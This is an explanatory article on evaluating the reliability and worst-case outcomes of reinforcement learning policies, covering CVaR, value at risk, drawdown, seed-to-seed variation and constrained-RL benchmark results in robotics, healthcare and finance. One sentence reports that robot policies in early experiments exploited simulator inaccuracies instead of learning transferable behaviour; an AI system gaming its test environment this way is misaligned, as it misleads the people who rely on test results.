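# Reliability and tail-risk evaluation of reinforcement learning policies in safety-critical domains

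## Why average return is not enough when failures are costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have used it to race simulated cars, control robots, time health prompts on phones and trade securities. They usually judge the result by its average score. Reliability evaluation measures how much the results vary around that average, and tail-risk evaluation measures how bad the worst results are and how often they occur. Both matter most in safety-critical work, where a single failure can wreck a machine, injure someone or bankrupt a fund.

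### How a policy gets its score

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop of reinforcement learning. An agent, the program that makes decisions, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures progress towards the designer's goal, and the environment moves to a new state. In a health app, the state might include a person's heart rate and reported stress, and the action might be whether to send a notification.

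A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. One complete run of a policy is an episode (or rollout), and the sum of the rewards in it is the return. Because most environments involve chance, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Standard textbooks therefore define the goal as maximizing the expected return. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) points out that this is an average over infinitely many episodes. Some researchers also count unsafe events separately, and this count, called the cost, should stay within a stated budget.

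Training is itself random, because the program starts from random settings, tries random actions and learns from randomly chosen batches of data. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and a training run is one complete training from one seed. In a demonstration from *GzDRL* (2026), a simulation toolkit for robot learning, five training runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided. Five runs with different seeds, and everything else unchanged, produced curves that spread widely.

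Benchmark scores are usually computed by training a policy with a few random seeds, running each resulting policy for a number of episodes, and averaging the returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) found that 3 to 10 training runs per task were typical and that five or fewer were common. The number is low largely because training takes so much computation. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time. The practice continues in recent work such as *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), which reports means and standard deviations over five seeds.

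### Two policies and a break-even point

Suppose policy A has a return of 10 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the remaining 1%, while policy B has a return of 4 in every episode. A's mean return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so a benchmark that ranks policies by mean return puts A first.

That ranking is sensitive to small changes in the cost or frequency of failures. The two policies tie if a failure costs 590 instead of 500, or if A fails in about 1.2% of episodes instead of 1%. A test of 100 episodes is also too small to settle the ranking. In such a test, A has a 37% chance of showing no failures, which would give it an average return of 10, and a 26% chance of failing at least twice, which would bring its average to −0.2 or lower.

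The general condition takes one line of algebra. Let b be the gain from a successful episode, L the loss from a failed one and p the probability of failure. The expected return is (1 − p)b − pL, which is positive only if

p < b/(b + L).

For policy A the threshold is 10/510, or just under 2%, if the alternative is to do nothing and earn zero. If a safe alternative earns s per episode, the threshold falls to (b − s)/(b + L), which gives the 1.2% above when the alternative is B.

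When L is much larger than b, the threshold is roughly b/L, which can be very small. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than about once per 100 million miles, and the company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that it does. Much shorter tests are nearly useless, because a car that crashes once per 10 million miles, ten times too often, would still finish a million-mile test without an accident about nine times in ten.

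Averages also hide bad episodes when researchers count cost separately from return. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They found the same pattern on a simulated navigation task, where an algorithm designed to respect such budgets had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in the worst tenth of its episodes. It also did not perform the task well. An average over the worst fraction of episodes is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

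### What expected value leaves out

The expected return in the driving example is useful to know but impractical to measure. In other cases, it would be a poor guide even if we knew it exactly.

One reason average return is not enough is that some harm is irreversible. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point per time step. A direct route needs only 10 steps, but it crosses a busy area, and each crossing carries a 1% risk that a passer-by will wreck the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, and a robot on the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. By the 23rd trip, the safe route has the higher expected total. The per-trip average is misleading because it is calculated as if every trip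 started with an intact robot. Most benchmarks work the same way, because the simulator resets before the next episode.

Longer episodes would fix the robot example but not the next one, also from Baumann and colleagues. A player starts with 100 and bets on repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Staking everything on each toss maximizes expected wealth, which then grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn 100 into 90. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,000 but the median player has about 0.5, because a few very lucky players raise the average while most of the others lose nearly everything. Policies trained on this game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, staked less recklessly but still ended with less than they started with. The remedies that Baumann and colleagues review target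 the growth of a single player's wealth over time instead of the average across players.

Expected value also ignores who bears the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that minimizes expected deaths concentrates the risk on one person. The rule also doesn't distinguish between people who accept a risk and people who have it imposed on them. For example, a pedestrian never agreed to the risk from a driverless car and may have gained nothing from its 100 million good miles.

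Choosing a better value for L, the loss assigned to a failure, does not resolve all of these problems with the mean. It probably does for a broken gearbox. For a death, the difficulty becomes choosing the number, and the toy example showed that a change from 500 to 600 can reverse the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if the description of each outcome includes violated rights and bad intentions, it still leaves out the moral significance of taking the risk. In the coin game, changing the loss values would not help because every loss already counts in full.

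### What a failure costs in robotics, healthcare and finance

In robotics, a failure can damage the machine, injure someone nearby or stop the work until a person arrives. Even ordinary practice takes time and sometimes human help. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out that earlier work on robot practice counts attempts, so an 18-second attempt counts the same as a 48-second one, and an attempt that ends with a person stepping in counts the same as one that doesn't. The robot's design also affects how well it withstands practice. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, requires a body that can survive the random movements of a policy still in training. The severity of a failure also depends on when it happens. A joint that gives way while an arm is folded at rest only needs repair, but the same fault could be fatal while the arm holds something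 heavy above a person. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the consequences of a hardware failure at each state and action, whereas much earlier work concentrated on detecting or preventing failures. Many robot benchmarks report a success rate, which counts a harmless miss the same as a serious injury.

In healthcare, failures harm patients, which limits testing as well as treatment. An engineer can crash a simulated robot a thousand times to learn how often it falls, but nobody may test drug doses on patients that way. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* notes that randomized exploration is rarely ethical in patient care, so most medical work relies on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from data recorded while someone else, usually a doctor, made the decisions. The harms are varied and often permanent. One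 system for managing drugs that can damage the kidneys, described in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, models eight terminal adverse outcomes, including acute kidney injury and septic shock. Milder failures also matter. Gazi and colleagues observe that badly timed health prompts can lead a person to delete the app, after which the policy can no longer help or learn from them.

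Average return can also mislead in finance, because losses compound, as in the coin game. A fund that loses half its capital has to double what remains to recover, and a fund that trades with borrowed money may have to close before it can. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists order execution, market making, portfolio allocation and hedging among the uses of reinforcement learning in trading. Hedging means trading to offset possible losses on a position such as an option. Most of the danger lies in market moves that few data sets contain. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained some hedging policies with a statistical theory of extreme events, to make better use of the few relevant observations, and others without it. The two kinds of policy hedged similarly under normal market conditions, so a test limited to those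 conditions would have shown little difference, but the policies trained with the theory lost less in extreme scenarios.

### Three sources of variation

A single average mixes together several kinds of variation, and a developer needs to know which kind is causing the trouble.

The first is variation between episodes of one trained policy. The policy stays fixed, but chance conditions differ between episodes, such as where the robot starts, how the patient responds, or what the market does. Measuring this variation shows how bad the policy's episodes can get and how often bad ones occur. The disasters in 1% of Policy A's episodes are an example.

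Performance can also vary between training runs. If a developer trains again with the same code and task but a new seed, the resulting policy may not be equally good. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures this variation separately from variation between episodes. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), runs of the same learning algorithm on a small test task called MountainCar either solved it, with a return near −130, or failed with exactly −200. The average return was −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, and neither figure is close to what any individual run achieved. In a larger study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026), 30% of PPO runs failed on one task.

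The last is variation between test and deployment conditions, which means that test results may not hold once the policy is deployed. The delivery robot's estimated 1% risk might be right for a small town and far too low for a big city. Gazi and colleagues note that in digital health the technology and its users can change substantially within a few years. A policy can also do well in testing for reasons that don't exist outside it. For example, *The Open Ant* reports that in early experiments policies exploited inaccuracies in the simulator instead of learning behaviour that carried over to the real robot.

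Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Ten thousand episodes of a single policy still come from one training run, and if they all took place in one simulator, they provide no direct evidence about how the policy would perform in a hospital ward. Which kind matters most depends on the user. A hospital that buys one finished policy and never retrains it has little reason to care how other seeds turned out, but it needs to know about the worst episodes and whether its own patients resemble those in the test data. A trading firm that retrains every month gets a new policy each time, which the previous month's tests did not cover.

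## Measuring the worst episodes of a trained policy

Running a trained policy many times without updating it gives a distribution of returns. If the designer counts unsafe events separately, it also gives a distribution of costs. Researchers describe the bad end of these distributions with five main measures: the probability of exceeding a budget, value at risk, conditional value at risk, the worst outcome observed and the maximum drawdown.

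### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The simplest measure is P(C > d), the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds its budget d. Value at risk (VaR) works in the other direction. It starts from a probability α and gives the lowest cost that episodes exceed with at most that probability:

VaR_α(C) = min{z : P(C > z) ≤ α}.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the whole of the worst fraction α:

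CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du.

For returns, where low numbers are bad, the same definitions apply to the lower end of the distribution. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) explains the difference between VaR and CVaR in terms of losses. VaR is the smallest loss in the worst cases, and CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in those cases.

Recall policy A, which returns 10 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the other 1%. Its worst 5% of episodes consist of the 1% that are disasters and another 4% that are ordinary, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is

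(0.01 × −500 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92.

At α = 0.01, the tail contains only disasters, and the CVaR is −500. The VaR at α = 0.05 is 10, the same as for a policy that never fails, because disasters occur in fewer than 5% of episodes. As α falls past 0.01, the VaR drops from 10 to −500.

Chan and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when many episodes have exactly the same return, as they do when the reward only records success or failure. Every episode of policy A is at or below its VaR of 10, so at α = 0.05 this definition gives 4.9, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages only the worst 5% of outcomes and gives −92.

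Neither VaR nor the probability of exceeding a budget depends on how bad the worst episodes are. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a designer who minimizes VaR would choose the second controller, despite its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. Minimizing CVaR would lead the designer to choose the first.

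VaR can also understate the risk of a fleet. At α = 0.015, one robot running policy A has a VaR of 10. Two independent robots have almost a 2% chance that at least one of them fails, so the VaR of their combined return is −490, although their separate VaRs add up to 20. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because the CVaR of a combined return is never worse than the sum of the separate CVaRs. This is one of the properties that led Acerbi and Tasche to prefer CVaR, and bank regulators have since moved to it from VaR.

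CVaR is still an average, so a CVaR of −92 could come from policy A or from a policy that returns exactly −92 in each of its worst episodes. It also needs a numerical value for every outcome, so the difficulty of putting a number on a death remains. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable to limit the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a collision.

### Choosing the size of the tail

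Suppose a third policy, C, returns 10 in 94% of episodes and −100 in the other 6%. The table compares it with policy A and with policy B, which always returns 4.

| Policy | Mean return | Chance of failure | VaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 1% | 10 | −92 | −500 |
| B | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3.4 | 6% | −100 | −100 | −100 |

If B is not available, the choice between A and C depends on α, because A is slightly better at 0.05 and C is much better at 0.01. Choosing α means deciding how much weight to give rare disasters against more frequent, milder failures, which cannot be settled with test data. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the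 worst possible cost. Translating α into a rate can help. If a robot makes 100 trips a day, about five of them fall in its worst 5% and one in its worst 1%.

The tester should fix α, the budget and the number of test episodes before seeing any results. If α is left open, the developer of policy A can report the CVaR at 0.05 and a rival with policy C can report it at 0.01, each choosing the level that favours their own policy. Chan and colleagues kept the number of adjustable settings in their reliability metrics low because people can tune such settings until the results look favourable.

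### Estimating the tail from test episodes

To estimate CVaR from n episodes, sort them and average the worst αn. Tetteh and Fleming, who test each policy for 100 episodes and use α = 0.1, sort the costs from C₁, the lowest, to C₁₀₀, the highest, and compute

(C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10.

At α = 0.1, a 100-episode test averages only the ten worst episodes, so one unusual episode can move the estimate a long way. At α = 0.05, the estimate for policy A averages the five worst episodes. It is 10 if the test contains no disasters (probability about 37%), −92 with one disaster (about 37%), −194 with two (about 18%) and −296 with three (about 6%).

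Small samples also make the estimate too favourable on average. At α = 0.01, the estimate from 100 episodes is the return of the worst episode. Over repeated tests of policy A, it would average about −313, although the true value is −500. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) studied small samples from distributions with very extreme outcomes and found that expected shortfall needed a larger bias correction than VaR did. In one of its data sets, the fitted tail was so heavy that the expected shortfall was infinite.

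The easiest way to get a confidence interval for CVaR is the bootstrap. It draws n episodes at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats, and computes the CVaR of this new sample. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrap intervals for CVaR tend to be too narrow. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) tested a version for financial time series and found that, with 500 observations, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so about 84% to 86% of the time. The bootstrap fails completely when a policy can fail disastrously but did not do so in any test episode. If all 100 episodes of policy A return 10, every new sample has a CVaR of 10, so the interval runs from 10 to 10.

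Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, give a more cautious method, which allows for costs that the test never showed. It relies on a theorem about how far a sample can differ from the distribution it came from. With 95% confidence, the true share of episodes above any given cost exceeds the observed share by at most

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

For a worst-case estimate, the tester then takes the share ε of episodes with the lowest costs, replaces each of those costs with b, the highest cost an episode can have, and recalculates the CVaR. The result is an upper confidence bound on the true CVaR if the episodes are independent.

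With 100 episodes, ε is 0.122, which is larger than the whole tail at α = 0.1, so the bound is b and the test establishes nothing. With 10,000 episodes, ε falls to 0.012. If b is 1,000 and all 10,000 episodes have zero cost, the bound is still about 122, partly because the method allows the same error everywhere in the distribution. When every episode has zero cost, a bound based on counting failures is much tighter. Even with a tighter bound, 100 episodes are usually too few to show that a tail is safe, although they can be enough to show that it is unsafe.

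Every method needs some assumption about costs that nobody has observed. Thomas and Learned-Miller originally wrote that their upper bound did not depend on the highest possible cost, but *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this. If costs have no known ceiling, the tester has to assume something else about the tail. For heavy-tailed costs, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes a limit on one of the distribution's moments, which are averages of powers of the cost.

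### The worst episode and the largest drawdown

Many people first ask how badly a policy did in its worst test episode. That result depends on the number of episodes, because running more can make it worse but never better. If F(x) is the probability that one episode's cost is at most x, the probability that n independent episodes all have costs of at most x is F(x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. For policy A, the chance that the worst observed return is −500 is about 10% in a test of 10 episodes, 63% in a test of 100 and almost 100% in a test of 1,000.

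A developer who runs 1,000 episodes will tend to report a worse "worst case" than one who runs ten, even if their policies are identical, so the comparison is fair only if both run the same number. CVaR estimates also vary, but they settle towards a fixed value as the number of episodes grows, provided that the true CVaR is finite. The worst possible outcome, unlike the worst observed one, does not depend on the number of episodes, but it is usually too strict a measure to be useful. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that would never leave the garage if its goal were never to crash.

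Maximum drawdown measures something that the other four miss, which is the order in which gains and losses arrive. If X_t is the value of a portfolio at time t, the maximum drawdown is its largest fall from an earlier peak:

max over t of (M_t − X_t), where M_t is the highest value up to time t.

Suppose two trading policies each start and finish with 100. One gains 10, loses 10, gains 10 and loses 10, so its maximum drawdown is 10. The other loses 10 twice and then gains 10 twice, so its maximum drawdown is 20. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014) explain in *Drawdown* that this difference matters even when the final returns are the same, because an investor who has borrowed money may have to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery.

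Like the worst observed episode, maximum drawdown tends to grow with the length of the record. It also depends on how often the value is recorded, because daily prices don't show a crash that reverses within the day. One record gives only one maximum drawdown, which is weak evidence about the next one. Goldberg and Mahmoud propose averaging the worst fraction of the maximum drawdowns from many periods of equal length, which amounts to applying CVaR to drawdown. Chan and colleagues apply the same idea to training, where a drawdown is a fall in performance from the best level reached so far.

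### Why a limit on mean cost leaves the tail free

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a safety limit to the usual goal. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is within the budget:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where R is the return of an episode. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for these algorithms, describe a limit on expected cost as the most widely adopted approach. In their experiments a policy counts as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25.

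Many algorithms enforce the limit d on mean cost by maximizing E[R] − λ(E[C] − d). The penalty weight λ rises when the measured mean cost exceeds d and falls when it is below d. Two policies with the same mean cost lead to the same change in λ, even if their worst episodes are very different.

A limit on the mean does restrict the tail slightly. Costs are never negative, so the mean must be at least α times the CVaR. Rearranged, this gives

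CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α.

A policy with a mean cost of 25 can average as much as 250 over its worst tenth of episodes. The mean cost would have to be 2.5 or less to guarantee, from the mean alone, that those episodes average no more than 25.

### Tail costs in navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming's October 2026 study measured how large the tail is in practice. It used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The study covered five algorithms that limit expected cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use a penalty like the one above, while CPO and FOCOPS restrict how the policy can change at each update. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and called it tail-safe if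 its CVaR at α = 0.1 was within the budget.

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Multiple of budget | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
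| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

None of the nine combinations was tail-safe. Eight also exceeded the cost budget on average, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown a problem, though not its full size. The ninth, CPO on PointGoal1, described earlier, met the budget on average, but its worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost.

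A second experiment produced a more extreme case on PointPush1, another navigation task. The controller OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a return of about zero, a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the largest CVaR possible with a mean of 20, so almost all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

Each row of the table averages only one to four training runs, and the largest multiple, 18.2, comes from a single run. But the second experiment repeated that combination with three seeds and found a similar average CVaR of 475. Violations this large are unlikely to be noise, even though each estimate uses only ten episodes per run.

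Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards:

- Feasibility gating learns to predict which states can still lead to a safe outcome. It pursues return only in those states and tries to reduce violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state lets the policy observe how much of the episode's budget remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget has run out.
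- A tail-driven Lagrangian sets λ from the tail of the costs in the ten most recent training episodes instead of from their mean.
- A quantile-CVaR critic predicts a distribution of future costs for each state and action, and penalizes the upper part of it.

Tetteh and Fleming made 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and only one seed. They put seventeen policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, through the standard test, and none was tail-safe. As the constraints became stricter, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The runs on PointButton1 followed the same pattern. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so that penalizing hazards also discourages the task.

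The results were very different for the locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for three of the four tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper) and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the remaining seed had a CVaR of 28.3. Other methods also succeeded on some tasks. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Ant with a higher return than OQ-SAC, and on HalfCheetah a single-seed run became tail-safe when its mean-cost target in training was 10 instead of 25. These successes are less certain than the failures in navigation. A policy that broke the speed limit throughout 1% of its 1,000-step episodes would have a CVaR of at least 100, yet 37% of 100-episode tests would contain no such episode.

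Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. Over 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high typical returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

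This is a useful diagnostic but a weak explanation, because it is partly circular. Any policy whose worst tenth of episodes averages within budget must already be safe in most episodes. The study also can't separate this factor from task type, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, because at least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task and none did on any navigation task.

A small experiment that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 shows why the size of violations matters as well as their frequency. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within budget and the CVaR was 41. With two hazards, 94% were within budget but the CVaR was 116. The second policy exceeded the budget less often, but its worst episodes were much worse. Each result comes from a single seed, so the comparison illustrates the measures but does not establish the effect of adding a hazard.

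### Training on a risk measure

A policy can be trained on the tail directly. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev, introduced a way to minimize CVaR for investment portfolios, and many reinforcement learning algorithms now include CVaR in some form. However, the CVaR used in training is often not the CVaR of the finished policy's episodes.

The risk measure used in training can differ from the one used in testing. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimizes the CVaR of the cost in a single typical period, not of the total cost over many periods. A policy with a small, steady cost in every period could have a low CVaR for a single period but a high one for the total. In OQ-SAC, the penalty applies to the worst quarter of predicted costs, while the test uses the worst tenth of actual costs. The predictions also discount later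 costs by 1% per step, so from the start of an episode, a violation at step 300 counts only about 5% as much as an immediate one, while the test counts both in full.

Tail-risk measurements can also differ in which policy produced the episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adjusts λ using the CVaR of recent training episodes. CVaR always indicates at least as much risk as the mean, but these episodes come from a policy that is still changing.

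Exponential utility is another common objective. It replaces the expected return with

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where a negative β makes bad returns count for more. For policy A the result is 3.4 at β = −0.001 and −87 at β = −0.01, so a designer who uses it prefers B in both cases. There is no α in the formula, and for β near zero it is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, which depends on good surprises as well as bad ones. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, also distinguish two versions of the objective. One applies the formula once, to the total discounted return. The other, which their algorithm is based on, applies it at every step to the estimated value of what comes next, and the two generally give different answers.

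Majumdar and Pavone show that applying CVaR only to the final total can make a plan look unacceptable at the start even though it will look acceptable at the next step whatever happens. Compounding the risk one step at a time removes this inconsistency. However, the resulting number is not the average of the worst tenth of episodes, and they concede that it is harder to interpret.

Tetteh and Fleming's results show that the training objective can be a poor guide to the measured tail. They trained WCSAC, which penalizes predicted CVaR at α = 0.1, on the locomotion task Hopper. Its measured CVaR averaged 180 over three seeds, about seven times the budget. On the same task, a version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean predicted cost was tail-safe on every seed.

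## Differences between training runs and the worst seed

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of each policy separately, then averaged the results over a few training runs. This average can hide a bad run, just as averaging over episodes hides a bad episode.

### Why the same code produces different policies

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the causes of differences between runs to nature and nurture. The random starting settings make two runs differ before either has seen any data, and each run then collects its own data by acting. A run that happens to reach the goal early practises reaching it, while an unlucky run keeps practising other behaviour, so a small early difference can grow. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, lacks this feedback, and Tanaka and Mahmood found that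 its results tend to vary less from run to run.

Agarwal and colleagues note that two runs with the same seed can still give different results because some GPU computations are not deterministic. Tanaka and Mahmood add that delays can have a similar effect in systems that learn in real time.

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained 20 policies that differed only in their random seed. The task was to move from any square of an 8 × 8 grid to any other within 16 moves, with a reward only on arrival. Dash tested each policy from every starting square to every goal. The grid and the finished policies are deterministic, so the test has no sampling error. The average success rate was 44%, but the worst seed reached 26% and the best 67%. Failed attempts ended in endless loops or at a wrong square that the policy never left.

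Limiting the length of episodes can make differences between training runs look smaller than they are. Patterson and colleagues tested an algorithm called EQRC on Mountain Car, where every step costs a point, and capped episodes at 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. With the shorter limits, bad episodes ended before the agent could lose many points, so the average looked better and the runs looked more alike. A similar limit probably explains why the failed Mountain Car runs in *RLDISCOVER* all scored exactly −200.

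### Testing an algorithm and testing a policy

A trading firm that retrains every month has to evaluate its training algorithm, while a hospital with one finished policy only has to evaluate that policy. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a breed of laboratory rat and a trained agent to a single rat. One agent's performance is not enough to judge an algorithm, just as one rat's run through a maze is not enough to judge the breed.

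The distinction affects how to spend a test budget. Suppose that policies from different seeds have mean returns with a standard deviation of 20, and that the episodes of any one policy have a standard deviation of 50. With k seeds and m episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall average is

√(20²/k + 50²/(km)).

If a tester divides 10,000 episodes among five seeds, the standard error of the mean return across seeds is 9.0. Dividing them among 100 seeds reduces it to 2.1, though the extra training may take far more compute than the tests. If only one policy will be used, all 10,000 episodes should go to that policy, and the standard error of its mean return is then 0.5.

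Chan and colleagues built their reliability metrics around this distinction. They measure an algorithm during training, both over time within one run and across runs, and a finished policy across its episodes. In each case they measure dispersion (the ordinary spread) and risk (how bad the worst part of the distribution is).

| Where the variation occurs | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes in performance, within a moving window | CVaR of the changes from one evaluation to the next, and CVaR of drawdown |
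| Across training runs | Interquartile range of the runs' performance, after smoothing | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Across episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of episode performance | CVaR of episode performance |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because training results often form two clusters: runs that have barely improved and runs that have learned the task.

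CVaR across runs measures how the worst seeds perform. The calculation is the same as for episodes, except that each run's final performance counts as one outcome. Estimating it takes many training runs, because at α = 0.05 the estimate from 20 or fewer runs is just the performance of the worst run.

Variation during training matters even to someone who will deploy only one policy, because training has to stop at some point. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compared versions of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a new method. Over the last 20 of 501 evaluations, the return of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation between 5 and 21 points, depending on the version and task. For the new method, it was at most 0.6 points. With DQN, stopping slightly earlier or later could therefore produce a noticeably different policy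 from the same seed.

Chan and colleagues applied their metrics to five algorithms on simulated control tasks and to four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games. They ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks, which makes results comparable across tasks but discards the size of the differences between algorithms. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Because ranks are relative, the algorithm ranked first for reliability may still be too unreliable to use.

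In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used several of these metrics to evaluate policies that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 policies for each reward function and setting, tested them for 1,000 episodes and counted the machines under the attacker's control. In MiniCAGE, a simulated office network, a simple reward given only while no machine is compromised led to an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for the benchmark's standard reward. But the average in the worst 5% of cases was 3.11 with the simple reward and 2.02 with the standard one. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards reduce risk as well as average harm. Their results in a second simulator, Yawning Titan, support this, but in this MiniCAGE comparison the simple reward reduced only the average harm.

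Bad seeds also appear in Yawning Titan. In one version of the task, the network has 50 machines, the defender moves first, and a perfect policy keeps every machine safe. The simple reward produced a perfect policy in 23 of 25 runs. The average over all 25 was 1.36 compromised machines, so the other two policies must have averaged about 17. The interquartile range is zero because more than three quarters of the runs have the same score, but the CVaR across runs at α = 0.1 is about 14 machines.

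### The interquartile mean and the runs it leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean in 2021 as a summary score for benchmarks with too few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see how much a published score might have changed with other seeds. The standard summary, the median score across games, was so unstable that it needed 50 to 100 runs instead of the usual handful.

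The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across every run of every game. With five runs on each of 26 games, that is about 65 of the 130 scores. A few extreme scores have little effect on the result, so its confidence intervals are much narrower than those of the median for the same amount of training.

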